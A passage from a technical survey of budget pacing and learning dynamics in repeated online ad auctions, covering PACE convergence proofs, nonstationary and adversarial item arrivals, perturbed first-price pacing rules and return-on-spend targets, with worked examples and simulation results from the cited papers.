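A's next multiplier is 0.25/1.2, or 0.208, and its limit is 0.167. B's next multiplier is 0.25, which equals its limit by coincidence. After the sixth auction, B's multiplier will fall to 0.214 if B wins another item 2 and rise to 0.3 if B loses.

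The first two auctions are furthest from equilibrium. A pays 3 for item 1, six times the market-clearing price, and then cuts its multiplier to half the equilibrium level. B has won nothing, so its budget divided by its average value won is infinite, and its multiplier is clipped to 1. As a result, B wins item 1 in the second auction, which never happens in equilibrium.

Mistakes like that soon stop. A wins item 1 and B wins item 2 whenever A's multiplier is more than a third of B's and less than twice B's, so the multipliers can be well off 1/6 and 1/4 without changing who wins. After that, the error comes mainly from chance in which items arrive. If item 1 has come up in 52% of auctions instead of 50%, A's average is 4% too high and its multiplier about 4% too low. This error is typically 1/√t after t auctions, or about 10% after 100 auctions and 1% after 10,000.

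Spending looks worse, since A has paid 4 and B has paid 2.5 over the five auctions, against a target of 1.25 each. PACE never compensates for this overspending, because its update doesn't use payments. Average spending approaches the target only because later auctions, with better multipliers, eventually outnumber the early ones.

### One function, minimized by many bidders

In a repeated market, the Eisenberg-Gale dual becomes the problem of minimizing

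F(β) = E[max over i of β_i v_i(θ)] − Σ_i B_i log β_i,

where θ is the next item and E is the average over the distribution of items. The first part is the expected highest bid. The second part is a sum with one separate term for each bidder, and each bidder can work out its own term.

No bidder knows the expected highest bid, but each bidder observes a sample of that bid's slope in every auction. As in the fixed market, the slope with respect to bidder i's multiplier is the value that i wins, here on average. The sample is therefore i's value for the item if i wins and zero if i loses.

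Dual averaging is an optimization method built for functions of this kind, with one part known and the other visible only through random samples of its slope. At each step it averages all the slopes seen so far, treats the unknown part as a straight line with that average slope, adds the known part and moves to the minimum of the sum. In the auctions the average slopes are the average values won, so the next multipliers minimize

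Σ_i (ū_i β_i − B_i log β_i).

This sum can be minimized separately for each bidder. The derivative of bidder i's term is ū_i − B_i/β_i, which is zero at the PACE update, β_i = B_i/ū_i. If this value falls outside the allowed interval, the best allowed value is the nearest endpoint, so the update clips β_i to that endpoint.

The bidders are therefore jointly running one optimization method on one function, without exchanging messages. Their problems depend on each other because everyone's multipliers help determine who wins. But the auction accounts for this when it picks the winner, so each bidder needs only the result.

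The same argument explains why PACE doesn't need a planner to divide tied items. When two bids tie, the highest bid has a kink, and awarding the item to either bidder gives a valid slope. In the earlier example where B's budget rises to four times A's, market clearing gives A 60% of item 1 and B 40%, although both bid the same amount for it. PACE never splits an item, but the two bids stay close together, and a win tends to push the winner's next bid just below its rival's. Over many auctions, the bidders' shares of the wins approach 60% and 40%.

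### From regret to distance

The convergence proof starts from the strong convexity of F, which means that for some modulus σ > 0, F curves upward at least as much as the parabola (σ/2)x² in every direction. The expected highest bid may not curve at all, so all the curvature has to come from the terms −B_i log β_i. Their second derivative is B_i/β_i², which equals B_i at a multiplier of 1 but only a hundredth of that at a multiplier of 10. The multipliers are clipped mainly because no single σ would work without an upper limit on them.

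The clipping interval must still contain each bidder's equilibrium multiplier. Gao and colleagues scale money so that all per-auction budgets add up to 1, and scale each bidder's values so that an average item is worth 1 to it. A bidder with per-auction budget B_i could then always afford a share B_i of every item, so in equilibrium it wins value of at least B_i per auction, and at most 1. Its equilibrium multiplier therefore lies between B_i and 1, and a slightly wider interval is safe.

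The next step treats the bidders as if one imaginary player chose all the multipliers. In auction t this player suffers the loss

F_t(β) = max over i of β_i v_i(θ_t) − Σ_i B_i log β_i.

Its regret R_t(β) is its total loss over t auctions minus the total loss from using the fixed multipliers β throughout. This regret has nothing to do with the profit of any actual bidder. A lemma that Xiao proved in 2010, and which *Nonstationary Dual Averaging and Online Fair Allocation* states in its clearest form, connects it to distance:

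‖β(t+1) − β‖² ≤ (2/(σt)) · (Δ_t − R_t(β)), where Δ_t ≤ (6 + log t)G²/(2σ).

Here ‖·‖ is Euclidean distance, and G is an upper bound on the size of the slopes, which are the values that winners get. The lemma holds for every sequence of items and every fixed β.

Since a squared distance cannot be negative, the lemma implies that the regret is at most Δ_t, so it grows no faster than log t. To bound the distance, we also need to know that the regret against the equilibrium multipliers β* isn't very negative. If items come independently from one distribution, it isn't negative at all on average. The multipliers for each auction are already in place before the item arrives, so the expected loss in that auction is F at those multipliers, and F is lowest at β*. Dropping the regret term leaves

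E‖β(t) − β*‖² ≤ (6 + log t)G² / (tσ²).

The mean-square error of the multipliers thus shrinks like (log t)/t. This is last-iterate convergence.

### What else converges, and how fast

The price of an item is the highest bid, which depends on the bidders' multipliers. Gao and colleagues show that this price differs from the market-clearing price by at most the largest possible value times the largest error in any multiplier.

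The average value each bidder has won converges at the same (log t)/t rate. When the clip isn't active, this average is the budget divided by the next multiplier, so an accurate multiplier implies an accurate average. The clip becomes active only when a multiplier is far from equilibrium, and the chance of that shrinks along with the mean-square error.

Average spending converges slightly more slowly, at (log t)²/t, because it still includes every payment made with an early, inaccurate multiplier. Averaging errors of size (log s)/s over all auctions s up to t adds the extra factor of log t.

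Bidders also end up with close to the best bundles available. A bidder's shortfall is the extra value it could have bought with the same total budget at the prices actually charged. The square of that shortfall per auction also shrinks like (log t)²/t. This calculation, like market clearing itself, takes prices as given.

For bidders who value unspent money, the rule hardly changes. The upper end of the interval becomes 1, since nobody wants to bid above value, and the lower end becomes B_i/(m_i + 2B_i), where m_i is bidder i's average value for an arriving item. In the two-bidder example, the lower ends would be 0.1 for A and 0.125 for B. The multipliers then converge to the first-price pacing equilibrium, again at a rate of (log t)/t. This version also suits independent bidders better, because the safe upper limit in the basic version depends on the sum of everyone's budgets, which no bidder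 can see.

The constants in these bounds are large. With n bidders whose budgets add up to 1, the smallest budget is at most 1/n. Since σ is no larger than the smallest budget, the bound on multipliers grows at least as fast as n², and the bound on values won at least as fast as n⁴. Even in the two-bidder market, where σ is 0.25 and the winner's squared value averages at most 6.5, the bound after 10,000 auctions allows a typical error of 0.4, which is larger than either multiplier. By then, the error from chance in the arrivals is only about 0.003.

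The experiments also suggest that convergence is much faster than the proof guarantees. Gao and colleagues built markets from three real data sets and one artificial one:

| Market | Bidders | Items | Source of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 1,500 | 1,500 movies | Movie ratings, with missing ones predicted |
| Household items | 2,876 | 50 products | Survey answers on willingness to pay |
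| Jokes | 7,200 | 100 jokes | Ratings |
| Artificial | 100 | A continuous range | Random linear functions |

All bidders had equal budgets, and items came up uniformly at random. Within ten auctions per bidder, most quantities were on average within 5% of their equilibrium levels, and the worst-off bidders were not much further off. In the MovieLens market, that is 15,000 auctions, with about ten wins for each bidder. (The paper gives the length of the runs as ten auctions per bidder in the main text but a hundred in the appendix.) Spending took much longer to settle than values won, which Gao and colleagues flag as a practical problem when budgets are real money.

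These markets are fairly easy because most people place some value on most movies and toasters. An advertiser, by contrast, may find nearly all ad slots worthless and wait a long time between wins. The bidders also spent play money with no outside use, so the experiments do not test the version for bidders who value unspent money.

### Known values and shared rules

PACE assumes that a bidder knows what an item is worth to it before bidding. An advertiser usually has only an estimate, but some errors in the estimates are harmless. If a bidder overstates all its values by the same factor, its average value won rises by that factor, its multiplier falls by the same factor, and its bids don't change. (This holds as long as the clip is inactive. A bidder who values unspent money and has reached the limit of 1 would overbid.)

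The theorem applies to whatever values the bidders use in the rule, so prices still converge when estimation errors differ between items, but to the market-clearing prices for the estimated values rather than the true ones. If the estimates improve over time, the distribution of values shifts during the auctions, and the basic theorem no longer applies.

The proof still holds if one bidder, instead of using PACE, bids on each item according to a fixed pattern and never adjusts. The highest bid is then the larger of this outsider's bid and the best bid among the others. It is still a convex function of the other bidders' multipliers, and its slope in each multiplier is still the value that bidder has just won. The outsider's bids act as minimum prices on the items, and the other bidders converge to the equilibrium of a market with those minimum prices. This equilibrium generally differs from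 the one a planner would compute if the outsider also had a budget and tastes.

If an outsider does adjust, the PACE bidders effectively face items whose minimum price depends on their own past bids, and the sequence of items may not resemble independent draws from a fixed distribution. This case is closer to the adversarial one below.

### Spending rates and hard caps

The theorem treats a budget only as a target rate of spending, so a bidder can exceed it along the way. Under a hard cap, the early overspending in the two-bidder example could leave A short of money for later auctions. With 20 auctions in total, A would have a budget of 5 and would spend 4 of it in the first five auctions, leaving 1 for the other fifteen.

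Early mistakes matter less over a long series, but chance still affects spending. In the two-bidder market over 10,000 auctions, chance alone moves A's total spending about 25 above or below its target of 2,500. If A overshoots by that much, a hard cap would shut it out of roughly the last 100 auctions. That is only 1% of the series, and the share shrinks as the series gets longer. In those auctions, however, B wins item 1 at its own bid of about 0.25, half the market-clearing price.

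A bidder could avoid running out of money by tracking how much it has left. Wang and Jiang study a bidder that can never bid more than its remaining money. It keeps a number that represents how scarce its money is and updates that number after each auction. Their regret bound allows the bidder's own values to change over time, though the bound loosens as they change more. It covers only a single bidder whose rivals bid from a fixed distribution. A market of such bidders might not reach market-clearing prices, because their combined updates do not necessarily minimize a single function.

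### Items that do not arrive independently

Real traffic changes with the hour, the day and the news. *Nonstationary Dual Averaging and Online Fair Allocation* keeps the PACE rule unchanged and examines how much of the convergence result holds under such changes. Xiao's lemma still applies because it holds for every sequence of items. But the proof also needs regret against the equilibrium multipliers to be nonnegative on average, and this can fail when arrivals change over time or depend on one another. The paper bounds how negative the regret can be in each of three cases.

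In the first case, items are independent but some come from the wrong distribution, for instance because a news event causes a surge of unusual searches. The paper measures the gap between two distributions by the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Each auction can lower the regret by at most an amount proportional to the gap between its own distribution and the overall one. If δ is the average of these gaps, the bound on the mean-square error is of order 1/t + δ, ignoring logarithms. If only a fixed number of arrivals are abnormal, δ shrinks like 1/t and the bound keeps its original rate, but if a fixed percentage are abnormal, the bound never falls below a level proportional to that percentage.

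The second case allows correlation that fades over time. For example, users who arrive within the same minute may resemble each other more than users who arrive an hour apart. Suppose that, given the past, the distribution of the item ι auctions later is within δ of the long-run distribution. The proof then pairs the multipliers in one auction with the item that arrives ι auctions later, which is nearly independent of them. The dual averaging update after auction t moves the multipliers by at most an amount proportional to 1/t, so they hardly change over ι auctions. The error is of order ι/t + δ. In a Markov chain, each item depends only on the one before. If the influence of past items also fades exponentially fast, the error is again of order 1/t up to logarithms, times a factor that depends on how quickly that influence fades.

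The third case is a repeating cycle. Auctions come in blocks of length q, such as a week. Auctions within a block can depend on each other in any way, but the blocks are independent of each other and all follow the same pattern. The error is of order q²/t. If q were known, a method could use only one randomly chosen auction from each block, which would reduce the error to order q/t. Not knowing q therefore increases the bound by up to a factor of q.

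The periodic bound is nearly uninformative for a large ad market. If a market runs 10,000 auctions a week, then q²/t equals 10,000 divided by the number of weeks, which would take centuries to become small. The actual error is probably much smaller, because after many weeks each update is so small that a whole week of them moves the multipliers only slightly.

The multipliers now approach the equilibrium of the average market over the whole period, and also the equilibrium a planner would compute afterwards from the items that actually came up. They don't follow the clearing prices of each hour or day. This seems reasonable for a weekly cycle, since an advertiser with a weekly budget should use one multiplier all week, but it works badly if the market changes permanently. PACE weights all past auctions equally, so if demand shifts for good after 10,000 auctions, the old data still make up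 half of each bidder's average after 10,000 more.

The paper tested PACE on a MovieLens market with 100 bidders and 300 movies, under four models of item arrival: independent, slightly corrupted, Markov and periodic. It ran 20,000 auctions on each of ten random item sequences per model. Under all four, multipliers and values won approached the levels a planner would compute afterwards, and PACE soon did better than dividing every item equally among the bidders. In a further test, larger corruption left larger errors.

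None of these arrival patterns is very demanding. The corruption in the main test faded like 1/t. The Markov chain moved between movies according to a randomly generated table, and with a random table of that size, the current movie probably has little effect on which movie appears a few steps later. The periodic runs shuffled the order within each 100-auction cycle, so bidders never faced a pattern such as a quiet night followed by a busy morning.

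### When someone chooses the items to cause trouble

In the most extreme case, an adversary picks the items after seeing how earlier auctions have gone. Gao and colleagues use a simple example to show that no rule that assigns items as they arrive can reach market-clearing outcomes against every such sequence. Ten bidders have equal budgets, and every item in the first half of the auctions is worth 1 to each of them. At least one bidder must end up with at most a tenth of these items. The adversary then fills the second half with items that are worthless to that bidder and very valuable to the other nine. A planner who knew the whole sequence would have given that bidder every item in the first half, so the bidder gets at most a tenth of its market-clearing value.

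The logarithmic regret in the convergence proof holds even in this example, but it compares the imaginary player's losses with those of fixed multipliers. *Nonstationary Dual Averaging and Online Fair Allocation* notes that this doesn't translate into a worst-case guarantee on what each bidder wins. Deriving such a guarantee from the regret requires multipliers close to the equilibrium ones, and here they may be far from them.

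Later work bounds the loss instead of proving convergence. Yang, Liao and Kroer (2023), in *Greedy-Based Online Fair Allocation with Adversarial Input*, note that when budgets are equal, PACE makes the same choices as a greedy rule that assigns each item to increase the product of all bidders' winnings the most. They prove that both rules stay within a bounded factor of the planner's result under certain natural limits on the values the adversary can choose.

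Yang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Online Fair Allocation with Best-of-Many-Worlds Guarantees*, also remove the clip. They object that setting the interval correctly requires knowing something about the equilibrium in advance, and that simple adversarial sequences can easily mislead the clipped rule. Without the clip, each item goes to the bidder with the largest B_i v_i/U_i, where U_i is the total value bidder i has won so far.

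Removing the clip takes away the guaranteed curvature that the original proof used. Also, a bidder who finds half of all items worthless has at least a 1 in 2^t chance of winning nothing in the first t auctions, and without the clip this would make its multiplier infinite and its average squared error meaningless. The new proof shows that the rule itself keeps multipliers in bounds. A bidder who has won little bids more and more aggressively, so with a probability that approaches 1, every bidder's average winnings stay above a fixed positive level after an initial period of order n log t auctions, where n is the number of bidders. The values won then converge at the same (log t)/t rate as with the clip, but without any prior knowledge, and with a proven upper bound that grows like n⁴ log n.

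For adversarial arrivals, the guarantees depend on how much a bidder's values can vary. Let ε be a lower bound on the ratio of any bidder's smallest positive value to its largest. In a long series, a bidder may value a rival's bundle, adjusted for differences in budget, at up to about 1 + 2 log(1/ε) times its own. If values vary at most tenfold, that factor is 5.6, and some sequences push PACE to this limit. With n bidders, the geometric mean of all bidders' winnings, weighted by budget, can fall short of the planner's by a factor n times as large. No online rule can avoid this gap entirely. With ten bidders and equal budgets, some sequences hold every online rule to less than a quarter of the planner's geometric mean, even when every value is 0 or 1.

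The factor of 5.6 is a weak fairness guarantee and does not measure whether prices clear the market. A more useful result on that question, from the same paper, concerns first-price auctions in which bidders value unspent money. Each bidder's multiplier is then the smaller of 1 and the budget divided by the average value won. With independent arrivals, each bidder's average value won plus unspent budget approaches its level in the first-price pacing equilibrium, with a mean-square error of order (log t)²/t. Yang and colleagues also ran the unclipped fair-allocation rule on two real data sets, keeping the items in their original order of arrival. It performed very well, although the arrivals were highly nonstationary.

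## First-price auctions: bidding up or down to meet a budget

PACE tracks the total value a bidder has won, while an older and cruder rule uses only whether the bidder's money ran out that day. *Dynamics of Bid Optimization in Online Advertisement Auctions* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) studies search advertisers who have daily budgets and bid on many keywords, each using a single multiplier for all of them. An advertiser whose money runs out before the end of the day divides its multiplier by e^ε, where ε is a small step size. Otherwise, it multiplies the multiplier by e^ε, capping the result at 1. With ε = 0.01, its bids move up or down by about 1% a day.

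Budgets here are hard caps that reset each day. An advertiser doesn't have to know its values in dollars. If it knows only the keywords' relative values, it can set the highest equal to its budget, set the others in proportion, and let the multiplier adjust the scale.

*The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021) describes this kind of adjustment as the basis of the pacing algorithms used in practice. *Convergence of Pacing Dynamics in Second-Price Auction Markets* (Afiouni and Kroer, 2026) cites accounts of such controllers at LinkedIn and Twitter.

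### Why nearly equal bids cause trouble

Suppose two advertisers compete for one keyword with 1,000 searches a day. Each has a daily budget of $500 and values every ad slot at $1. The market-clearing price is $1, since their combined $1,000 then buys exactly 1,000 slots. But suppose the first advertiser bids 50.5 cents and the second bids 50 cents. The first wins every auction until its money runs out after 990 searches, and the second gets the last ten. The next day the first lowers its bid to 50 cents and the second raises its bid to 50.5 cents. They keep swapping bids each day, and the seller collects about $505 a day instead of $1,000.

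Each advertiser spends only about half its budget over any two days, so both should be bidding more. Their bids don't rise overall because the rule considers only whether the budget ran out, not how much was left, so an increase one day cancels a decrease the next. A rule that raised bids in proportion to the unspent budget would avoid this problem. The day's winner, having spent exactly its budget, would keep its bid, and the loser would raise its own.

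The underlying problem is that an advertiser's spending jumps when its bid passes its rival's. It gets ten slots if it bids just below the rival and 990 if it bids just above. No bid wins half the slots, which is what each advertiser gets in equilibrium. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because the bids are almost never exactly equal.

Borgs and colleagues therefore have the auctioneer perturb the bids. In every auction, the auctioneer multiplies each bid by e^(−η), drawing a new random η between 0 and δ for each bidder. The highest perturbed bid wins, and the winner pays its original bid. With δ = 0.1, an advertiser who bids 1% more than its rival wins about 60% of the auctions, and it must bid about 10% more to win them all. An advertiser's spending now rises smoothly with its multiplier. At bids of around 50 cents, the two advertisers spend roughly $300 and $200 a day, so neither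 runs out of budget and both keep raising their bids. In a simulation that started from 20 cents, bids stopped rising at 50 cents without the perturbation and reached $1 with it.

The gain is much smaller in less contrived markets. In 150 random markets with ten bidders, five keywords and three slots per keyword, the perturbation made convergence significantly more likely. It also raised revenue and the total value won in 79% to 97% of cases, but only by 1.5% to 5% on average.

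The results also hold if the winner pays its perturbed bid, so the bidders could add the noise themselves instead of leaving it to the center, provided they all did.

### Why the perturbed bids converge

Borgs and colleagues prove convergence to within a chosen tolerance γ. If the step size is small enough, then after some day every advertiser's money lasts for at least a fraction 1 − γ of each day. From then on, each advertiser also either spends at least a fraction 1 − γ of its budget each day or has a multiplier of at least 1 − γ.

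The proof relies on two properties of first-price auctions. If all bids change by the same factor, the same bidders win and every payment changes by that factor. If a bidder's rivals raise their bids while its own stays fixed, it wins no more and pays no more than before.

An advertiser that ran out of money yesterday has just divided its multiplier by e^ε, and no rival has cut its multiplier by more than that. If every rival had cut by the same factor, the advertiser's rate of spending at the start of the day would fall by a factor of e^ε. Rivals who cut less, or who raised their bids, can only reduce it further. So the spending rate of any advertiser over budget falls by at least this factor each day.

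An advertiser who was within budget yesterday may bid more today while its rivals bid less. But the perturbation guarantees that a small change in multipliers causes only a small change in spending, so with a small enough step the advertiser cannot go from below its budget to far above it.

After enough days, an advertiser whose multiplier is more than a step below 1 spends at least a fraction 1 − γ of its budget. To see why, suppose it spends less. Spending changes little from day to day, so the advertiser was also within budget the day before, and it responded by raising its multiplier by a factor of e^ε. No rival raised its multiplier by a larger factor, so the advertiser's spending rate rose by at least that factor. So it was spending even less the day before, with an even lower multiplier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day. But a multiplier that starts at α and grows by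 a factor of e^ε every day reaches 1 within ln(1/α)/ε days, so it could not still be more than a step below 1 this late.

"Approximate equilibrium" here refers to spending, not to how close the multipliers are to their equilibrium values. The multipliers never settle, because an advertiser whose multiplier is below 1 moves it by a full step every day. The theorem guarantees that spending is close to balanced on every late day, not just on average.

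A second theorem shows that as both δ and γ shrink to zero, prices approach the market-clearing prices, and each advertiser's value won plus unspent money approaches its equilibrium level. The limit is the first-price pacing equilibrium of Conitzer and colleagues. For any fixed perturbation and tolerance, some error remains, and the theorem gives no rate at which it disappears.

### Other payment rules, and how long the guarantee takes

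*Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* turns the two properties of first-price auctions into conditions that other payment rules can meet. The first is that when rivals lower their bids, a bidder who keeps its own bid fixed never pays less. The second concerns common scaling. If p_i(b) is what bidder i pays when the bids are b, there must be some κ > 0 such that

p_i(λb) ≥ λ^κ p_i(b) for every λ ≥ 1.

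First-price payments satisfy this with κ = 1. Both conditions also hold for first-price auctions of ranked slots and for proportional sharing, where each bidder gets a fraction of the item equal to its share of the total bids and pays its bid for that fraction. Second-price payments meet the scaling condition but not the first condition, because a higher rival bid can raise the price the winner pays.

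The bidding rule is almost the same as before. In each round, if a bidder's expected payment exceeds its budget, it divides its multiplier by e^η, where η is the step size. Otherwise it raises the multiplier by the same factor, up to a maximum of 1. The perturbation multiplies each bid by a random number between 1 − δ and 1, and payments depend on the perturbed bids. The multipliers are a γ-approximate equilibrium if every bidder pays at most 1 + γ times its budget, and every bidder who pays at most 1 − γ times its budget has a multiplier of at least 1 − γ.

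In the earlier two-bidder market with budgets of 0.5, A's equilibrium multiplier is 1/6. With δ = 0.2, the perturbation lowers A's average payment by 10%, which raises the equilibrium multiplier to 0.185. Any multiplier for A from about 0.167 to 0.204 is then within the tolerance of γ = 0.1.

The guarantee holds if the step size is at most γ/C, where

C = nV / (δ B_min).

Here n is the number of bidders, V is an upper bound on the value any bidder could get in a round, and B_min is the smallest budget. Every bidder then stays within 1 + γ times its budget after

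T = (1/(κη)) · ln( (V/B_min) / (1 + γ) )

rounds. Both conditions hold after 2T + (1/η) ln(1/α_min) rounds, where α_min is the lowest starting multiplier.

These numbers get large quickly. With ten bidders in first-price auctions, V equal to 20 times the smallest budget, δ = 0.2 and γ = 0.1, C is 10 × 20/0.2 = 1,000. The step size can then be at most 0.0001, so each round changes a multiplier by 0.01%. The budget condition is guaranteed after about 29,000 rounds and both conditions after about 58,000, even if every multiplier starts at 1. At one round per day, 58,000 rounds take almost 160 years. If one bidder starts at 0.1, the bound grows by 23,000 rounds.

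In simulations, the rule converged faster than the theorem guarantees. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* simulated it in ranked-slot auctions and in proportional sharing, with 10, 20 or 30 bidders, 25 random markets for each combination, and the largest step size the theorem allows. The average amount by which bidders exceeded their budgets fell below the 10% tolerance after 11% to 25% of the guaranteed time T. For the worst-off bidder in each market, this took 20% to 36% of T. Unnecessarily low multipliers also disappeared within the guaranteed time. Part of the gap is probably because the bound allows for a bidder who starts by paying V, while the simulated bidders started from random multipliers.

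Even so, 11% to 25% of 29,000 rounds is about 3,200 to 7,300 rounds, which would take 9 to 20 years at one update per day. In the same paper, a version of PACE that also runs the whole market in every round came within an average of 0.3% of the equilibrium multipliers after 300 rounds in single-item markets with 50 bidders.

Steps larger than the proof allows may still work well. Borgs and colleagues used a 1% step in the two-advertiser simulation, about 16 times what their proof would allow there for a 10% tolerance. The bids still reached $1, and at that rate a climb from 20 cents takes only about 160 days.

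### Why a round cannot be a single auction

In both papers, every item in the market is sold in each round, and the multipliers stay fixed during the round. The later paper's rule compares the budget with the expected payment, averaged over the perturbations, whereas a bidder with own-auction feedback sees only what it paid. This difference matters little if a round contains many auctions. When two advertisers split 1,000 searches evenly on average, chance typically moves each one's spending by about 3%.

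The rule fails when each round has only one auction. Suppose a bidder has a budget of 10 cents per auction and the items it wants cost $1 each. To stay within budget, it should win one auction in ten. But the rule raises its multiplier after each loss and lowers it by the same amount after each win, so at that rate the multiplier would keep climbing. It levels off only when the bidder wins half the auctions, and by then the bidder is spending at least five times its budget. So unlike PACE, this rule can't adjust after every auction. The bidder has to pool many auctions into each round, so a guarantee that takes 58,000 rounds requires far more than 58,000 auctions.

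### Adjusting in proportion to the gap

The second rule in *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* uses the size of the gap as well as its direction. It is a form of multiplicative weights, in which each bidder's next multiplier is

α_i · e^(−η(p_i − B_i)), up to a maximum of 1,

where p_i is its expected payment in the round and B_i is its budget for the round.

This rule needs a weaker condition on payments. If a bidder raises its own bids by some factor while its rivals' bids stay fixed, its payment must rise by at least some fixed positive power of that factor. Common scaling implies this when the condition on rivals holds, because a bidder then pays at least as much when only its own bids rise as when everyone's rise together.

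In return, the theorem gives a weaker guarantee. Average spending over T rounds exceeds the budget by at most an amount proportional to 1/T, but spending in any single round may be well over. Each unit of overspending lowers the logarithm of the multiplier by η, and each unit of underspending raises it by at most η. The multiplier never falls below some positive level, because at very low bids the bidder cannot spend its budget and the rule raises the multiplier again. Total overspending is therefore bounded, however many rounds are played.

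The theorem also states that rounds in which a bidder underspends with a needlessly low multiplier become a vanishing share of all rounds. The proof shows that such rounds can occur only in an initial stretch of limited length. But this part of the theorem requires a step size between a lower and an upper limit, and it assumes that the lower limit is the smaller one, which is false for ordinary first-price auctions. In the ten-bidder example with equal budgets, the lower limit is at least 9,000 times the upper one, so no step size qualifies. The paper gives looser limits for markets where rivals have little effect on what a bidder pays. The bound on average spending holds for any step size.

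In the simulations of this rule, payments were proportional to the square of the bid, and the ranked slots were almost identical, each worth 0.1 percentage points less than the one above. After 30,000 rounds, no bidder's multipliers made it overspend its budget by more than 0.25% on average. These markets are unusual, so the results are weak evidence about first-price auctions in which close rivals compete for the same item.

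### Stable bids that do not clear the market

In a first-price position auction, the highest bidder gets the top slot, the next gets the second, and so on, and each pays its bid for every click. Borgs and colleagues noted in 2007 that their convergence proof extends easily to this auction, but that the bids no longer approach a market equilibrium.

An example from *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* shows why. Three bidders value a click at 10, 5 and 1, and three slots bring 1, 0.6 and 0.2 clicks on average. The bidders have large budgets, so each bids their full value.

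| Slot | Clicks | Winner | Price | Gain to bidder 1 | Gain to bidder 2 | Gain to bidder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Bidder 1 | 10 | 0 | −5 | −9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | Bidder 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −2.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | Bidder 3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

At these prices, bidder 1 prefers slot 2 and bidder 2 prefers slot 3. Nobody has a positive reason to buy slot 1, yet its price is 10. All three bidders satisfy the conditions for a pacing equilibrium, so they have no reason to change their multipliers.

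Market clearing can fail when an auction has several slots because each slot's price depends on the bid of whoever holds it, so clicks are cheaper further down the page. A single-item auction has no cheaper version of the same item. If bidders could buy any quantity of any slot, market clearing would fail whenever an auction had two useful slots and two different positive bids. If each bidder can take at most one slot per auction, as in the table, it fails only in some markets.

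The paper used simulations to measure how often bidders preferred a different allocation under this one-slot limit. It counted a bidder as dissatisfied if its allocation gave it at least 5% less gain than the best one it could afford at the going prices. The standard market had 20 bidders and ten auctions with five slots each. Each slot brought 60% as many clicks as the one above it, and about 70% of bidders had multipliers below 1. Dissatisfaction was more common, and the losses larger, when the slots were more alike or there were more of them. Both fell as the number of bidders per slot rose from 1 to 16. This makes sense because, with more bidders per slot, the next bid down is usually close to one's own, so moving down a slot saves little per click.

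The losses also depended heavily on budgets. Bidders with low multipliers did almost as well as they would have with their best affordable choice, but losses rose sharply as multipliers approached 1. A bidder with a multiplier of 1 makes no profit on its own slot, so if another affordable choice would be profitable, the bidder misses all of that profit. In markets with 20 bidders and 20 slots per auction, doubling every budget raised the share of bidders with a multiplier of 1 from 27% to 68%.

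## First-price auctions with return-on-spend targets

Many advertisers give their bidding software a minimum return as well as a budget. With a return-on-spend target of 2, for example, the total value won must be at least twice the total paid. *No-Regret Online Autobidding Algorithms in First-price Auctions* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the overwhelming majority of advertisers now use software that maximizes value under such a target.

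*Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) notes that equilibria with return targets have been studied less than equilibria with budgets, and that bidders may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) describes how return targets can make bids chaotic in second-price auctions.

In *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers*, Liu, Shen and Wang adapt the learning rule of Gao and colleagues to bidders who want as much value as possible within a budget and a return-on-spend target. Each bidder uses only its own values, wins and losses. If everyone in a first-price auction follows the rule, their multipliers approach those a planner would compute, but these clear the market only under a modified definition of market clearing.

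### How a target breaks ordinary market clearing

Suppose two bidders with large budgets both value the only item for sale at 2 and have a target of 2. At a price above 1, neither may buy any part of the item, because every fraction would cost more than half its value. At a price of 1 or less, each wants the whole item, since leftover money is worthless to it. Total demand therefore falls from two units to zero as the price rises above 1, and no price makes demand equal to the one unit for sale.

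Budgets alone do not cause this problem. If each bidder had a budget of 1 and no target, demand would fall smoothly as the price rose, and at a price of 2, each bidder could afford exactly half the item.

Bidders who value unspent money also avoid it. When an item's price equals its value to such a bidder, the bidder is indifferent between buying all of it, half of it or none. A bidder with a return-on-spend target prefers to buy the whole item. At a price of 1, half the item and the whole item both meet the target exactly, but the whole item brings twice the value.

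### Dividing tied items

Liu, Shen and Wang deal with this by modifying the equilibrium so that the seller offers each bidder a share of each item. A bidder offered part of an item can ask for at most that part, while a bidder offered all or none of it can ask for up to the whole item. As in the usual definition, each bidder picks the most valuable bundle that its budget and target allow, the seller maximizes revenue, and demand equals supply.

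In the example, the seller can set a price of 1 and offer each bidder half the item, or split it 90% and 10%. Giving everything to one bidder doesn't work, because the definition puts no limit on a bidder offered nothing, and that bidder would still ask for the whole item.

This is a form of central coordination, and it goes further than the tie-splitting in markets with budgets alone. In those markets someone may also have to divide a tied item 60–40, but each bidder's share uses up its money, and it could not do better at the going prices. Here the bidders are rationed, in economists' terms, because each would buy its rival's half at the same price and has the money to do so. The market clears only because the definition disregards that demand.

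The learning rule doesn't produce the division by itself either. Both bidders in the example would bid 1 in every auction, because the target holds their multipliers down and winning does not lower them further. The platform's tie-breaking rule would then determine who wins each item, and a rule that always favors the lower-numbered bidder would give that bidder every item. Under PACE with budgets alone, the shares even out over time.

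The modified definition also has a flaw unrelated to ties. The paper states that all its equilibria have the same prices, but the earlier two-bidder market is a counterexample. A values the two items at 3 and 1, B values them at 1 and 2, and each has a budget of 0.5. Give both a target of 1, which is too low to matter. The program's prices are 0.5 and 0.5, but prices of 0.4 and 0.6 also satisfy the definition:

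| Bidder | Share of item 1 | Share of item 2 | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1/6 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 5/6 | 0.5 |

A would like more of item 1 at 0.4, but only one unit exists, so it spends its last 0.1 on item 2. B gets more value per dollar from item 2 than from item 1, so it spends everything on item 2. Conitzer and colleagues require each bidder to have a single rate of return, which would exclude this extra equilibrium because A gets 7.5 units of value per dollar from item 1 and 1.7 from item 2. The learning result doesn't depend on whether this equilibrium is excluded, because the convex program has only one set of optimal prices.

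### The target as a cap on the multiplier

A return target involves payments, and the Eisenberg-Gale program contains no prices, so the target is easier to add to the dual, where prices appear. In the Eisenberg-Gale solution, bidder i pays β_i for each unit of value it wins, so it gets 1/β_i of value per dollar. A target of τ_i therefore adds the cap β_i ≤ 1/τ_i to the dual, whose objective is still Σ_j p_j − Σ_i B_i log β_i.

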